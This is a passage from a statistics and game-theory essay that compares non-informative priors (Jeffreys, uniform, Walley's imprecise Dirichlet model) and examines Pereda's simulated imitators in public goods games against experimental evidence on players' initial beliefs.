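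Kass and Wasserman reported in 1996 that hardly anyone still claimed that a particular prior was truly non-informative. They compared priors such as Jeffreys's to the default option in a computer package, to use when there is too little information to choose otherwise.

A convention that authors must follow stops them from picking a prior that favours the result they want. But choosing a prior is only partly like choosing a unit. Converting feet to metres leaves the length unchanged, whereas replacing the Jeffreys prior with the uniform one after five donations lowers the probability of a 4 from 0.44 to 0.36. Someone who bets on the next donation will do better with one of these probabilities than with the other. Kass and Wasserman warn that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, which is also when a convention would have the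 most influence on the result.

Bernardo wants an objective prior to let the data dominate, and he defends such priors as a baseline. He interprets probability as personal belief and says he would not always be prepared to bet on the results of his own reference priors. But an analyst can compare the posterior from the baseline with the posterior from a personal prior to see how much the personal opinion contributed.

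Suppose a player's experience amounts to a beta prior with both parameters equal to 5 for the probability that someone gives nothing. One of the five observed players gave nothing. This prior gives a probability of 0.40 that the next player gives nothing, and the arcsine law gives 0.25. If 20 of 100 players had given nothing, the two probabilities would be 0.227 and 0.203. The player's experience therefore changes the prediction a good deal after five observations but very little after a hundred.

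This check is useful even if the baseline is no one's belief. But it measures the effect of an opinion relative to another prior, not relative to having no opinion. With the uniform prior as the baseline, the gap after five observations would be 0.11 instead of 0.15.

In *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) replies to Kadane and Fienberg by appealing to how well priors perform. Questioning an expert carefully involves far more discussion than a paper can report, so readers usually have to take a personal prior on trust. They can judge a standard prior more quickly because statisticians have already studied how it behaves. Berger worries most about the 99% of users who will never be sophisticated Bayesians. Without a standard prior, many of them would choose a vague-looking one that specialists know to be terrible.

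Berger looks for good priors in one situation after another rather than for one overarching principle. He agrees that the Jeffreys prior for a covariance matrix is bad and says statisticians have known this for about 30 years, but he calls finding a believable personal prior for that problem "an incredibly daunting task". He judges priors partly by how often the resulting intervals contain the true value, though he does not treat this as an absolute requirement. In some problems, any method that guarantees 95% coverage must sometimes give the whole real line as its interval.

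I think this answers Kadane better than the appeal to convention does, because anyone can repeat the tests. It also makes the case for one half depend on the problem, since the prior does well for a single proportion and badly for a thousand categories with three observations. The defence does not challenge the subjectivist account of belief, as Berger acknowledges when he writes that, in terms of the philosophy of reasoning, "I am a complete subjective Bayesian".

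### Norton's argument that ignorance is not a probability

Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that complete ignorance is a definite state, but that no probability distribution can represent it. He starts from an example of Keynes's, in which we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The principle of indifference gives France a probability of 1/3, but 1/2 if we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles. Norton blames the assumption that degrees of belief must add up as probabilities do, whereas philosophers usually blame the principle. Without that assumption, France, Ireland, Great Britain and the British Isles can all have the same degree of belief, which he calls $I$.

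He reaches the same result without merging anything. Imagine waiting for a message in code and then learning that the sender is using another code book, in which each code stands for the negation of what you had thought. If you know nothing about the subject, Norton says, this should not change how strongly you believe what a given code stands for. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A completely ignorant person believes any claim $A$ exactly as strongly as not-$A$, unless logic alone settles it.
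2. If $A$ implies $B$, the person believes $B$ at least as strongly as $A$.
3. If $A$ implies $B$, then not-$B$ implies not-$A$, so the person believes not-$A$ at least as strongly as not-$B$. Since each claim has the same degree of belief as its negation, the person also believes $A$ at least as strongly as $B$. The two degrees are therefore equal.
4. When neither claim implies the other, a third claim such as "$A$ and $B$" links them. So every claim that logic leaves open has the same degree of belief.

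This state cannot be a probability distribution. "Gives 0", "gives 2" and "gives 0 or 2" would all have probability $I$, and additivity would require $I + I = I$. Then $I$ would be zero, the value for something impossible. Bayes's theorem fails as well. If there are 1,000 possible outcomes and we learn that one of the first 999 has occurred, the new probability of the first outcome would be $I/I = 1$. We would be certain of it and, by the same calculation, of each of the other 998.

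The reasoning is valid, but the premise about negations is doubtful. In the donation game, the negation of "gives 4" is "gives 0, 2, 6, 8 or 10". A player who has read the rules can see that five of the six amounts would make it true. Norton could reply that this player is not completely ignorant. Even without any rules, though, "land or sea" is true whenever "land and sea" is true, and in other cases too. Someone with no evidence about land or sea might therefore reasonably believe "land or sea" more strongly.

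Swapping claims with their negations is also a less convincing symmetry than exchanging two labels. Exchanging labels preserves which claims imply which, while negation reverses the direction of implication. If the swap applied to every claim, a person would believe a contradiction as strongly as a logical truth. Norton excludes contradictions and logical truths by stipulation.

The state of ignorance also doesn't help anyone learn. It is resistant to Bayes's theorem, and Norton gives no other way to get from five observed donations to a prediction. He asks whether the state is useful, and answers that it already occurs in reasoning about indeterministic physical systems. His description of formal priors as "partial ignorance" priors at best is more useful for statistics. To use the Jeffreys prior, a player must already know the categories and believe that the order of the observations does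 not matter.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996 Peter Walley proposed a model that keeps Bayes's theorem but gives up the single prior. Bernard explains how the imprecise Dirichlet model works:

1. Choose a prior strength $s$.
2. Take every Dirichlet prior with that strength. Their pseudo-counts are $s t_1, \dots, s t_k$, where the $t_i$ can be any positive numbers that sum to one.
3. Update each prior in the usual way, which gives parameters $n_i + s t_i$.
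4. Calculate the predictive probability under each, $(n_i + s t_i)/(n + s)$.
5. Report the limits of these predictions, which they approach as $t_i$ goes to 0 or to 1:

$$\frac{n_i}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}$$

The limits are called the lower and upper probabilities. Walley interprets them as prices for a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens. The lower probability is the most a person should be willing to pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least they should accept for selling it. At prices in between, they may decline to trade. The philosopher Seamus Bradley describes such sets of priors as a way to weaken the demand for coherence instead of invariance, since the usual form of coherence requires a single price for buying and selling.

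Before any data, the interval for each donation runs from 0 to 1. Its width after $n$ observations is $s/(n+s)$, so it halves after the first $s$ observations. The table shows the results after the five donations in the running example (one of 0, three of 4 and one of 6).

| Quantity | s = 1 | s = 2 | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(next gives 4) | 0.500 to 0.667 | 0.429 to 0.714 | 0.438 |
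| P(next gives 0), same for 6 | 0.167 to 0.333 | 0.143 to 0.429 | 0.188 |
| P(next gives 2), same for 8 and 10 | 0 to 0.167 | 0 to 0.286 | 0.063 |
| P(next gives 0, 2 or 4) | 0.667 to 0.833 | 0.571 to 0.857 | 0.688 |
| Expected donation | 3.00 to 4.67 | 2.57 to 5.43 | 4.13 |

The Jeffreys prior for six categories has a strength of 3, so it belongs to neither set. Its prediction for a 4 lies outside the interval for $s = 1$. With 100 observations in the same proportions, the interval for a 4 would shrink to between 0.588 and 0.608 even with $s = 2$.

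The interval distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence, which a single probability does not. With two categories and $s = 2$, the interval for the probability that the next player gives nothing runs from 0 to 1 before any data. After 100 players have given nothing and 100 have given something, it runs from 0.495 to 0.505.

The bounds also do not depend on how we divide up the categories, which no proper symmetric prior can achieve. Four of the five players gave 0, 2 or 4 units. If we record only "low" and "high", the formula with $s = 1$ gives bounds of 4/6 and 5/6 on the probability that the next donation is low. If we keep all six amounts, the pseudo-counts of the three low ones can add up to anything between 0 and $s$, so the bounds are again 4/6 and 5/6. We cannot get the upper bound by adding the three separate upper bounds, because that counts the same unit of prior strength three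 times and gives 7/6.

Bernard uses the same idea to compare the standard priors. An analyst who may subdivide categories at will can bring the prediction from Perks's prior as close as they like to either bound for $s = 1$, and can move the predictions from the Jeffreys and uniform priors anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Objections to the imprecise model

The analyst must still choose $s$. As $s$ approaches zero, the model approaches Haldane's prior and the analyst learns too fast from the data. As $s$ grows without limit, the set expands to include every prior and the analyst never learns anything. Walley suggested 1 or 2. Bernard supports 1 by showing that, for two categories, the bounds it gives contain the answers from the usual objective priors and from standard significance tests. With 8 successes in 10 trials, the probability that the success rate is at most one half lies between 0.011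 and 0.055, and the p-values under several stopping rules also fall in that range.

The case for $s = 2$ comes from estimating an average. If a prior puts a pseudo-count of 1 on a donation of 0, 1 on a donation of 10, and almost nothing on other amounts, its strength is 2 and the average donation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. Bernard regards the choice of $s$ as unsettled and hopes for a new principle that would set an upper limit on it.

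The choice has visible effects when data are few. Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, report a complaint from the discussion of Walley's paper that, after a single observation, the lower probability that the next one will be the same is $1/(1+s)$, which is 1/2 for $s=1$ and 1/3 for $s=2$, the recommended values. If the first player gives 4 units, a player using the uniform prior would put the chance of another 4 at 2/7. Both versions of the model rule out 2/7 as too low, although one donation is hardly enough evidence to do so.

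The argument about matches also applies to the model itself. Before any data, the probability that two players give the same amount is

$$\frac{1 + s\sum_i t_i^2}{1+s}$$

With six donations, the sum is smallest when every $t_i$ is 1/6. The lower probability of a match is therefore 0.58 with $s = 1$ and 0.44 with $s = 2$, both higher than the Jeffreys prior's 0.375. The model thus makes a fairly strong assumption about pairs of donations, even though it makes none about any single donation. Bernard uses the term "near-ignorance" for this reason, and acknowledges that some prior probabilities are not vacuous unless $s$ is infinite.

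For single donations, the starting interval from 0 to 1 has the opposite drawback of giving no help to a player who has to act in the first round. The player could prepare for the worst case, but that means acting on the most pessimistic prior in the set. Intervals can also remain wide in large samples. With $s = 1$, if none of 100 players gives 10 units, the probability that the true rate of such gifts exceeds 1 in 1,000 still lies between 0 and 0.905.

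Coolen and Augustin object to the invariance. Suppose three draws from a bag of marbles give one yellow, one blue and one white, and we want the probability that the next is red or yellow. Walley's model with $s = 1$ gives 1/4 to 1/2 however we record the draws. Their alternative gives 0 to 2/3 if we record only "red or yellow" and "other", and 0 to 1 if we record every colour. They argue that more detailed records should reduce precision somewhat, much as extra parameters do in a statistical model. This is hard to accept as an account of what a person should believe, because someone with the detailed record could narrow the interval by ignoring part of the record.

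Their method takes into account how many different categories have appeared, which Walley's ignores. After five draws of the same colour, they put the probability of a new colour between 0 and 1/5, and after five different colours, between 0 and 1. Walley's model with $s = 1$ gives 0 to 1/6 in both cases, although a new colour is surely more likely in the second.

The most damaging result concerns errors in the data. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, show that if an observer might mistake any category for any other, however rarely, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 no matter how much data is collected. This happens because the set includes extreme priors. Under a prior that makes it almost certain that everybody gives 4 units, the best explanation of a recorded 6 is a recording error. However many 6s are recorded, the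 set contains a prior extreme enough that errors remain the best explanation for all of them.

In their example with two categories, 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the prediction for the rarer category stays far below 1 until its $t_i$ exceeds about 0.99999. Excluding the priors beyond that point would let the model learn again, but choosing the cutoff requires an opinion about how extreme the category probabilities could be.

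## The prior as a model of a player's first beliefs

A player who has to act in the first round cannot wait for data to narrow an interval, so modelers often give each player a single Dirichlet prior over what the others will do. Used this way, the prior is a hypothesis about what the player believes, and experiments can count against it.

### Keeping count of what others do

Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, describes a simple model in which the pseudo-counts of a Dirichlet prior represent a player's initial beliefs about another player's actions. Each observed action adds 1 to that action's count. The player then uses the predictive probabilities to choose a best response, an action with the highest expected payoff.

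In Boutilier's example, two players each go left or right, and both score 1 if they end up on the same side. Both start with parameters (1, 1), so they choose at random. If both go left, the parameters become (2, 1), and both go left from then on. If they go to different sides, each expects the other to repeat the move, so they swap sides and miss each other again. Their parameters are then (2, 2), and they choose at random once more. Boutilier remarks that equal parameters give a uniform prior over the other player's strategies only when they all equal 1.

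Starting values of one half would produce the same moves, because the moves here depend only on which of the two parameters is larger. The pseudo-count makes a difference when a player needs a probability higher than one half to act. Suppose a joint project is worth joining only if the other player joins with a probability above 0.7. After seeing the other player join once, someone with the Jeffreys prior predicts 0.75 and joins, while someone with the uniform prior predicts 0.67 and stays out.

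Responding to counts predates this Bayesian version. In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player treats the relative frequencies of an opponent's past actions as the opponent's strategy and plays a best response to it. According to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), the name comes from Brown's description of a process one player could carry out alone, by introspection. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) adds that Brown's method began as a way to calculate equilibria and that researchers only later interpreted it as a theory of learning. The standard form weighs all past moves equally, while weighted versions favour recent ones.

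Fictitious play also needs starting values. *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams* (2016) allows any non-negative initial weights and adds 1 to the weight of each observed action, the same way a Dirichlet prior is updated. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) credits Drew Fudenberg and David Levine with the general point that a best response under a Dirichlet prior is essentially fictitious play. This is because a player calculates an action's expected payoff by averaging over the opponent's possible next actions. The average depends only on the predictive probabilities, so the player's uncertainty about them doesn't affect the choice.

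Both methods assume that the opponent draws every action from the same fixed distribution, which is usually false because the opponent is learning too. Fictitious play still reaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Boutilier notes that it also does so in coordination games like the one above if players choose at random between equally good actions, but that it isn't guaranteed to reach one in games in general.

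#### Learners in a changing population

Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, study a setting in which the assumption of a fixed distribution holds. Players meet a new random opponent each period and learn from their own matches, and newcomers replace players who leave. In a steady state, the population's behaviour stays constant even though its members are still learning, so each player is right to treat opponents' actions as draws from a fixed distribution.

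Fudenberg and He prove that as players become more patient and live longer, steady-state play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Patience matters because a player may have to try an unattractive action to find out how others respond to it. Fudenberg and Levine proved a similar result in 1993, but they required lifetimes to grow fast enough relative to patience, a condition the new theorem doesn't need.

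The theorem covers independent Dirichlet priors with any positive parameters, and any prior whose density stays within fixed multiples of theirs. This includes pseudo-counts of one half and one, but not Haldane's zero. Some condition on the prior is necessary, because if a prior puts positive probability on a single point, a player can stick with an inferior option forever, however patient they are. In a three-player game, Fudenberg and He also construct smooth priors under which play never reaches a Nash equilibrium. These priors link a player's beliefs about how the same opponent would act at different points in the game, so what the player sees at one point increasingly discourages them from experimenting at others.

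This supports the Dirichlet family but not any particular pseudo-count. The theorem describes patient players with long experience, whereas the choice between one half and one matters most for beginners.

### Players who imitate

In the public goods game, beliefs about others make no difference to a player who wants only money. If each unit in the pool returns 0.1 units to every member, a gift of 10 costs the giver 9, whatever anyone else does. Such a player using fictitious play therefore gives nothing in every round. The prior can affect donations only if players have some other reason to care what the group does.

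Pereda assumes that people want to bring their own behaviour into line with the group's. The simulated players do not try to maximise anyone's earnings, and the factor by which the pool grows plays no part in their decisions. A game runs as follows:

1. Every player starts with the same Dirichlet prior over the six donations.
2. In the first round, each player draws a donation at random from the prior predictive probabilities.
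3. The players see how many members of the group chose each amount.
4. They add these counts to the pseudo-counts and calculate new predictive probabilities.
5. Each player draws the next donation at random from these probabilities, and the game returns to step 3 until the last round.

An imitator thus chooses a donation at random, using their forecast of the others' donations as the probabilities. Someone who thinks that 30% of the group will give 4 units gives 4 units with probability 0.3. The imitators all have the same prior and see the same counts, so they always hold the same beliefs, and their donations differ only by chance.

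Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, use a more general rule, which also starts from a Dirichlet prior over other people's choices. If $s_j$ is the share of people whom a player expects to choose option $j$, and $v_j$ measures how attractive the player finds that option, then

$$P(\text{choose } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_j}\,s_j^{\,f}}{\sum_i e^{\lambda v_i}\,s_i^{\,f}}$$

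The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the player's own preferences count. The exponent $f$ measures conformity. When $f$ is above 1, the player copies the majority more than in proportion to its size. Pereda's imitators are the special case with $\lambda = 0$ and $f = 1$.

Dvorak and Fischbacher tested their model on 174 students, who chose between two paintings or between two answers to a factual question. In each task, they made 50 decisions alone and then 10 after seeing what five others had chosen. Both their own preferences and the choices of others affected their decisions in every condition. Preferences mattered more for paintings, and social learning more for factual questions. This suggests that people in a donation game also have preferences of their own, such as a wish to keep their money.

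The prior is hard to identify from data like these because changing the exponent can have nearly the same effect as changing the pseudo-count. Take two players with no preference between the options, one with the uniform prior and $f = 1$, the other with the Jeffreys prior and $f = 0.83$. If three, four or five of the five others chose an option, the first player chooses it with probability 0.571, 0.714 or 0.857, and the second with probability 0.569, 0.713 or 0.880. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to use samples of different sizes or ask players directly what they expect.

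### Four versions of the model

Pereda chooses one half because the players in version A of the model have "no initial knowledge" of how people behave in such games. Pereda therefore wants "the least informative prior possible" and one that is invariant. These are the usual statistical reasons for the Jeffreys prior, but invariance doesn't indicate what a newcomer to the game expects.

Version B gives the players some knowledge of how people behave, through a prior that Pereda estimated from earlier experiments. Its parameters, for donations from 0 to 10 in order, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.32, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.11. Versions C and D add players who never respond to the group. Free riders, who always give nothing, make up 6% of the group, and full cooperators, who always give 10, make up 5%. Pereda took these figures from the same experiments by counting people who made the extreme choice in more than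 80% of rounds. Version C uses the data-based prior with these fixed players, and version D uses the Jeffreys prior.

Pereda ran each version 100 times with 100 players and 100 times with 1,000. Each run produced 84 numbers, the percentage of players who chose each of the six amounts in each of 14 rounds. A clustering algorithm then grouped runs with similar numbers. The percentages in the table are shares of runs.

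| Version | Prior | Fixed players | Runs with 100 players | Runs with 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jeffreys | None | 31% mostly near the middle or above; 32% with many low donations; 21% mostly 2 units; 16% in three smaller clusters | 98% in one cluster |
| B | Data-based | None | 49% near half the endowment; 36% similar but more spread out; 15% in four smaller clusters | 97% in one cluster, close to the prior |
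| C | Data-based | 11% | 86% polarised between 0 and 10; 6% with nearly everyone giving 10; 8% less polarised | 81% mostly near the middle; 17% similar, with more gifts of 4; 2% in two smaller clusters |
| D | Jeffreys | 11% | 82% strongly polarised; 18% in five smaller clusters with similar behaviour | All much alike |

#### Chance in small groups

Pereda argues that the runs with 100 players vary because a group of this size does not give the players enough information to make their behaviour uniform. In versions A and B, random drift is a simpler explanation. If 22 of 100 players happen to give 2 units in the first round, when the expected number was about 17, each imitator gives 2 units in the next round with a probability of about 0.22. The chance deviation therefore persists, and further deviations add to it.

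The size of this effect can be calculated from the rules. In version A, the expected average donation is 5 in every round. By round 14, the average in a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.0 with 100 players and 0.4 with 1,000, so large groups stay close to the prior throughout, as Pereda found. The rules also imply that neither version can produce a general decline in donations, although donations may fall by chance in a particular run.

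#### Polarisation in versions C and D

Fixed players change the outcome because they never copy anyone while everyone else copies them. In version C with 100 players, let $x_t$ be the expected share of the group that gives 0 or 10 in round $t$. The data-based prior has pseudo-counts of 0.1 and 0.11 for these two amounts, so

$$x_{t+1} = 0.11 + 0.89\cdot\frac{100\,x_t + 0.21}{101}$$

The first term represents the fixed players, and the second represents the imitators. The share rises from 30% in round 1 to 60% in round 6 and 82% in round 14.

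This calculation assumes that players use only the previous round's counts, as in Pereda's steps. This is in effect an extreme form of weighted fictitious play, in which players forget all earlier rounds and return to the original prior each time. If the counts accumulated over the whole game, the extreme donations would reach only 51% by round 14. Pereda reports that most players gave all or nothing by the end of the typical run, which fits the rule without accumulation much better.

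The same formula gives 41%, 65% and 80% for version D, which starts from the Jeffreys prior. By the last round, the choice of prior has almost no effect on polarisation, which the fixed players cause under either prior.

The results for 1,000 players are harder to explain, because the published rules do not produce the reported effect of group size in version C. With 5% and 6% of the group fixed, the rules give an expected 84% at the extremes in round 14, slightly more than with 100 players. But Pereda reports that most of the larger runs stayed near the middle, with far fewer extreme donations. The simulation may have used five and six fixed players in total at both group sizes, which would make the expected share about 32%. This explanation is a guess, since Pereda specifies percentages.

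### How well the model matches real groups

Pereda concludes that version C with 100 players behaves like real groups of that size, but that the model does not reproduce the behaviour of 1,000 people. The human data come from *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019), in which Spanish volunteers made one decision a day for 14 days, with the same six possible donations. In every condition, first-round donations averaged close to half the endowment (46.6%).

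The feedback people saw made a large difference. In a group of about 100 that saw only the average donation, choices stayed clustered around the middle. Two other groups saw only how many people had chosen each amount, as the simulated players do, and their donations had moved to the two extremes by round 6. When people saw both the average and the full distribution, their donations clustered around 6 to 8 units.

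The group of 1,000 saw only the average. It behaved much like the smaller group with the same information, and Pereda and colleagues found no relevant effect of size. Because the model's 1,000 simulated players see the full distribution, these data cannot test it. The model's failure at that size may therefore be weak evidence of how people would behave with the same information.

The match at 100 is also weaker evidence than it may appear. Pereda judged it by comparing heat maps of the donations and calculated no measure of fit. The 2019 paper had already used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, to compare the experimental groups, and a similar calculation could have ranked the four versions. Only two human groups saw the distribution alone, and they began with 96 and 80 active participants. Version C's prior and share of fixed players also came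 from these experiments, so its resemblance to real behaviour in the first round is expected. The later polarisation is a more independent success, although it follows largely from the fixed players.

Evidence about individuals is mixed. In the two groups that saw only the distribution, 46% and 50% of participants made donations that had no significant correlation with the group's average or with either of its two most common choices. This seems to be only weak evidence against imitation, because an imitator in Pereda's model draws a new donation at random each round, and over 14 rounds many imitators would also show no significant correlation. The experiments also showed that the free riders were mostly different people from round to round, and that only about 17% of people made the same choice at least 80% of the time. Random copying would produce this turnover, but so would people varying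 their donations without looking at the group.

### What the comparison of priors can show

Versions A and B differ only in their prior, as do C and D. Neither pair cleanly tests ignorance against knowledge, because the two priors differ in both strength and mean donation. The Jeffreys prior has a strength of 3 and a mean of 5, while the data-based prior has a strength of 1 and a mean of 4.54.

The data-based prior has a strength of 1 because Pereda used proportions, which sum to one, as pseudo-counts. Players who know how people behave therefore give that knowledge the weight of one observation, while players who know nothing give their prior the weight of three. The informed players abandon their starting opinion more quickly, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

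Suppose a player sees three others, two of whom give 4 units. The predicted probability that the next player gives 4 is 0.417 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.58 under the data-based prior. Two hypothetical priors help separate the causes of this difference. The first, Perks's prior, spreads its pseudo-counts equally but has a strength of 1. The second keeps the proportions of the data-based prior but triples every parameter.

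| Prior strength | Equal pseudo-counts | Data-based proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.493 |

Weakening the Jeffreys prior to a strength of 1 closes most of the gap between 0.417 and 0.58, even though it gives the player no information about how people behave. To test what such information contributes, a modeller would have to compare priors of equal strength, such as Perks's prior and Pereda's data-based one.

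With 100 visible decisions, the choice of prior has little effect on the predictions, so they provide little test of it. If 40 of 100 people give 4 units, the prediction is 0.393 under the Jeffreys prior and 0.399 under the data-based one. The prior then matters mainly in the first round, before there are any counts. But first-round choices depend only on the prior mean, which is the same for Perks's prior, the Jeffreys prior and the uniform prior, so all three would lead to the same first round in version A. The results still differ little in round 14, when the standard deviation of the average donation is about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9 under the three priors. Pereda's simulations therefore give no reason to prefer one half to any other pseudo-count that is equal across categories.

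A much stronger prior would change the results even in a large group. Suppose the informed players treated their knowledge as if they had watched 100 people, so that every parameter of the data-based prior was 100 times as large. Since the players return to this prior every round, the expected share of extreme donations in version C would level off at about 37%, and most of the polarisation would disappear. Version C, which most resembles the experiments, therefore depends on the informed players giving their prior knowledge very little weight.

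Smaller groups would better test what players believe at the start. If imitators follow Pereda's rule, fewer than 40 further choices would put the predictions after three observed choices, 0.417 and 0.58, two standard errors apart. Separating 0.393 from 0.399 as clearly would take about 26,000 choices.

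## Objections to starting players from ignorance

Pereda gives the players in version A the Jeffreys prior because they know nothing about how people behave in such games. This reasoning confuses a statistician's ignorance with a player's. A statistician who uses the prior to report survey results wants to keep personal opinions out of the conclusions, and nobody has to believe that the prior is true. In a simulated player, the same distribution is a claim about what that player expects and how readily they change their mind. It implies, for example, that a newcomer thinks two strangers have a 0.375 chance of giving the same amount. The derivation of one half uses only the list of possible donations, so it is no evidence that newcomers have these expectations.

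A modeller may also be unsure what players believe even when each player is confident in their own belief. The joint project from the previous section is worth joining only if the other player joins with probability above 0.7. If every player starts at one half, nobody joins in the first round, but if half the players start at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, half of them join. A modeller who cannot tell the players apart would put the average belief at one half in both cases. To represent the modeller's uncertainty, the model needs a range of starting beliefs across players rather than a vague belief in every player.

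Some theories of cooperation already treat players' beliefs as facts about the players. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player privately knows their own altruism and has a belief about the other's. That belief may be wrong, and the other player need not share it. The paper argues that these beliefs, rather than altruism itself, sustain cooperation, and that how well they withstand doubt matters.

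Pereda could reply that version A is meant to show what ignorant players would do. A simulation can show this once the modeller has defined ignorance. But the result helps explain real behaviour only if real players start out in a similar state, which experiments can check.

### First moves and first beliefs

Imitators who start from the Jeffreys prior give 50% of the endowment on average, close to the 46.6% that people gave in the first round of the experiments by Pereda and colleagues. The distribution of donations fits less well. In Pereda's data-based prior, which comes from the same experiments, 32% of donations are 4 units and 7% are 8 units, while the Jeffreys prior predicts about 17% for each. If 100 people chose in the data-based proportions, a chi-squared test would reject equal probabilities with a p-value of about 0.0001.

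However, donations are an imperfect guide to beliefs. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured the two separately in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*. Their 140 students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member. In one part of the experiment, the students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. In the other, they played ten rounds in groups that changed at random. They estimated the others' average contribution before learning each round's result, and were paid a small amount for accuracy.

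Fischbacher and Gächter classified 55% of the students as conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, and 23% as free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and 10% fitted no category. We can't infer what free riders expect from what they contribute. On average, people also gave less than they expected others to give in almost every round of every session. A prior built from first-round donations, like Pereda's, is therefore likely to make players too pessimistic about each other.

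The average first contribution was 8 tokens. Someone who thought all contributions equally likely would expect an average of 10. Fischbacher and Gächter's fitted equation, combined with the average of the students' stated plans, predicts that this person would give about 7.4. But someone who knew from experience that people usually give about half would also expect 10. The average first contribution therefore doesn't show whether the students were ignorant or well informed.

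Beliefs and contributions may also have a common cause, such as a player's generosity. *Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions* (Smith, 2025) finds that beliefs affect contributions about half as much as a simple regression suggests. *Explaining Cooperative Behavior in Public Goods Games* (Ackermann, 2019) finds that preferences and beliefs together explain more than half the variance in contributions. Behaviour in a one-shot game did not differ from behaviour in the first round of a repeated one, so first moves seem to reflect players' existing preferences and beliefs more than any plan to influence later rounds.

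#### Even odds, held more firmly than one half implies

The best evidence that people start from ignorance comes from a more abstract game. In Possajennikov (2017), *Belief Formation in a Signaling Game without Common Prior*, a sender privately learns which of two types they are and sends one of two messages. The receiver sees the message and chooses one of two actions. The 216 participants played 36 rounds, with new pairs each time. In the first round and every fifth round after it, they stated their beliefs and earned more money for more accurate answers.

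Of the 56 receivers who did not know how common each type was, 31 first answered exactly 50%, and the average first answer was 54%. Senders' first beliefs about receivers' actions were also close to even when neither side knew the probabilities. Every symmetric prior predicts this starting point, but the players then changed their beliefs much more slowly than the Jeffreys prior implies. Possajennikov estimated the pseudo-count per outcome that best fitted the later answers. The table shows the beliefs those estimates imply for someone who starts at 50% and then sees the same outcome once or five times. It omits the slight discounting of older observations in two of the fitted models.

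| Belief | Pseudo-count per outcome | After one observation | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Sender's type, given the message | 2.29 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Receiver's action | 2.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Sender's type, before the message | 5.30 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

These estimates may exaggerate how firmly people held their first beliefs. The payment rule guaranteed about three quarters of the maximum payment to anyone who answered 50%, so cautious players had a reason to answer near 50% whatever they believed. Possajennikov also fitted one value to everyone, which would mix players who learn quickly with players who never change their answers. Still, the smallest estimate is more than four times the Jeffreys value.

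People have more definite expectations when a situation is familiar. In one study from *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, 113 participants read short scenarios about two people of different rank and predicted who would be generous. They expected generosity from the higher-ranked person in some scenarios and from the lower-ranked person in others. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, 2023) discusses earlier evidence that the name or description of a game changes what people expect of others without changing their own preferences. Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior however the game is described, as long as the number of options is the same.

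### Similar actions, different players and changing opponents

Donations of 4 and 6 units are more alike than donations of 0 and 10, but a symmetric Dirichlet prior treats all pairs the same. With $k$ possible donations, the correlation between the probabilities of any two is $-1/(k-1)$, or $-0.2$ when $k=6$. This correlation does not depend on the pseudo-count, so replacing one half with another value would not help.

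A player could instead form a belief about how generous the group is. Suppose the player treats each donation as five separate decisions about whether to give 2 units, with the same unknown probability $q$ of giving each time, and starts with the arcsine law for $q$. After seeing one gift of 8, this player raises the probability of a 10 from 0.25 to 0.34 and lowers that of a 0 from 0.25 to 0.01. Under the six-category Jeffreys prior, both would fall from 0.17 to 0.125. *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder* uses a related approach for choices between pairs of payoffs. Its model describes a partner by two preference parameters, so each observed choice is informative about many others. Participants infer these parameters over 54 trials.

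The Dirichlet prior has an advantage when a group behaves unexpectedly. In the two groups that saw only the distribution of donations, people moved towards giving everything or nothing. If half of 100 people give 0 and half give 10, the player who thinks only about $q$ settles on one half, and so gives a probability of 0.62 to a donation of 4 or 6 and only 0.06 to a donation of 0 or 10. A player with the Jeffreys prior would give a donation of 0 or 10 a probability of 0.98. A player who treats all categories as unrelated learns more slowly at first but does not rule out polarisation.

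#### One belief for everyone

Pereda's players all start with the same belief, but real players do not, according to *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024). Aoyagi and colleagues asked people about their opponents during repeated prisoner's dilemmas. People's beliefs about the opponent's next action were generally accurate, but their beliefs about the opponent's overall strategy varied considerably from person to person. In a 2021 version of the paper, Aoyagi and colleagues also report that people tend to overestimate how many others use the same strategy as they do.

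This is easy to fix within the Dirichlet family, because each player can have different pseudo-counts. Giving them different pseudo-counts would change little in Pereda's model, because the expected first-round donations depend only on the average belief, and after that 100 observed donations outweigh the prior. Differences between players matter much more when people act only above some threshold, as in the joint project.

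#### Opponents who learn

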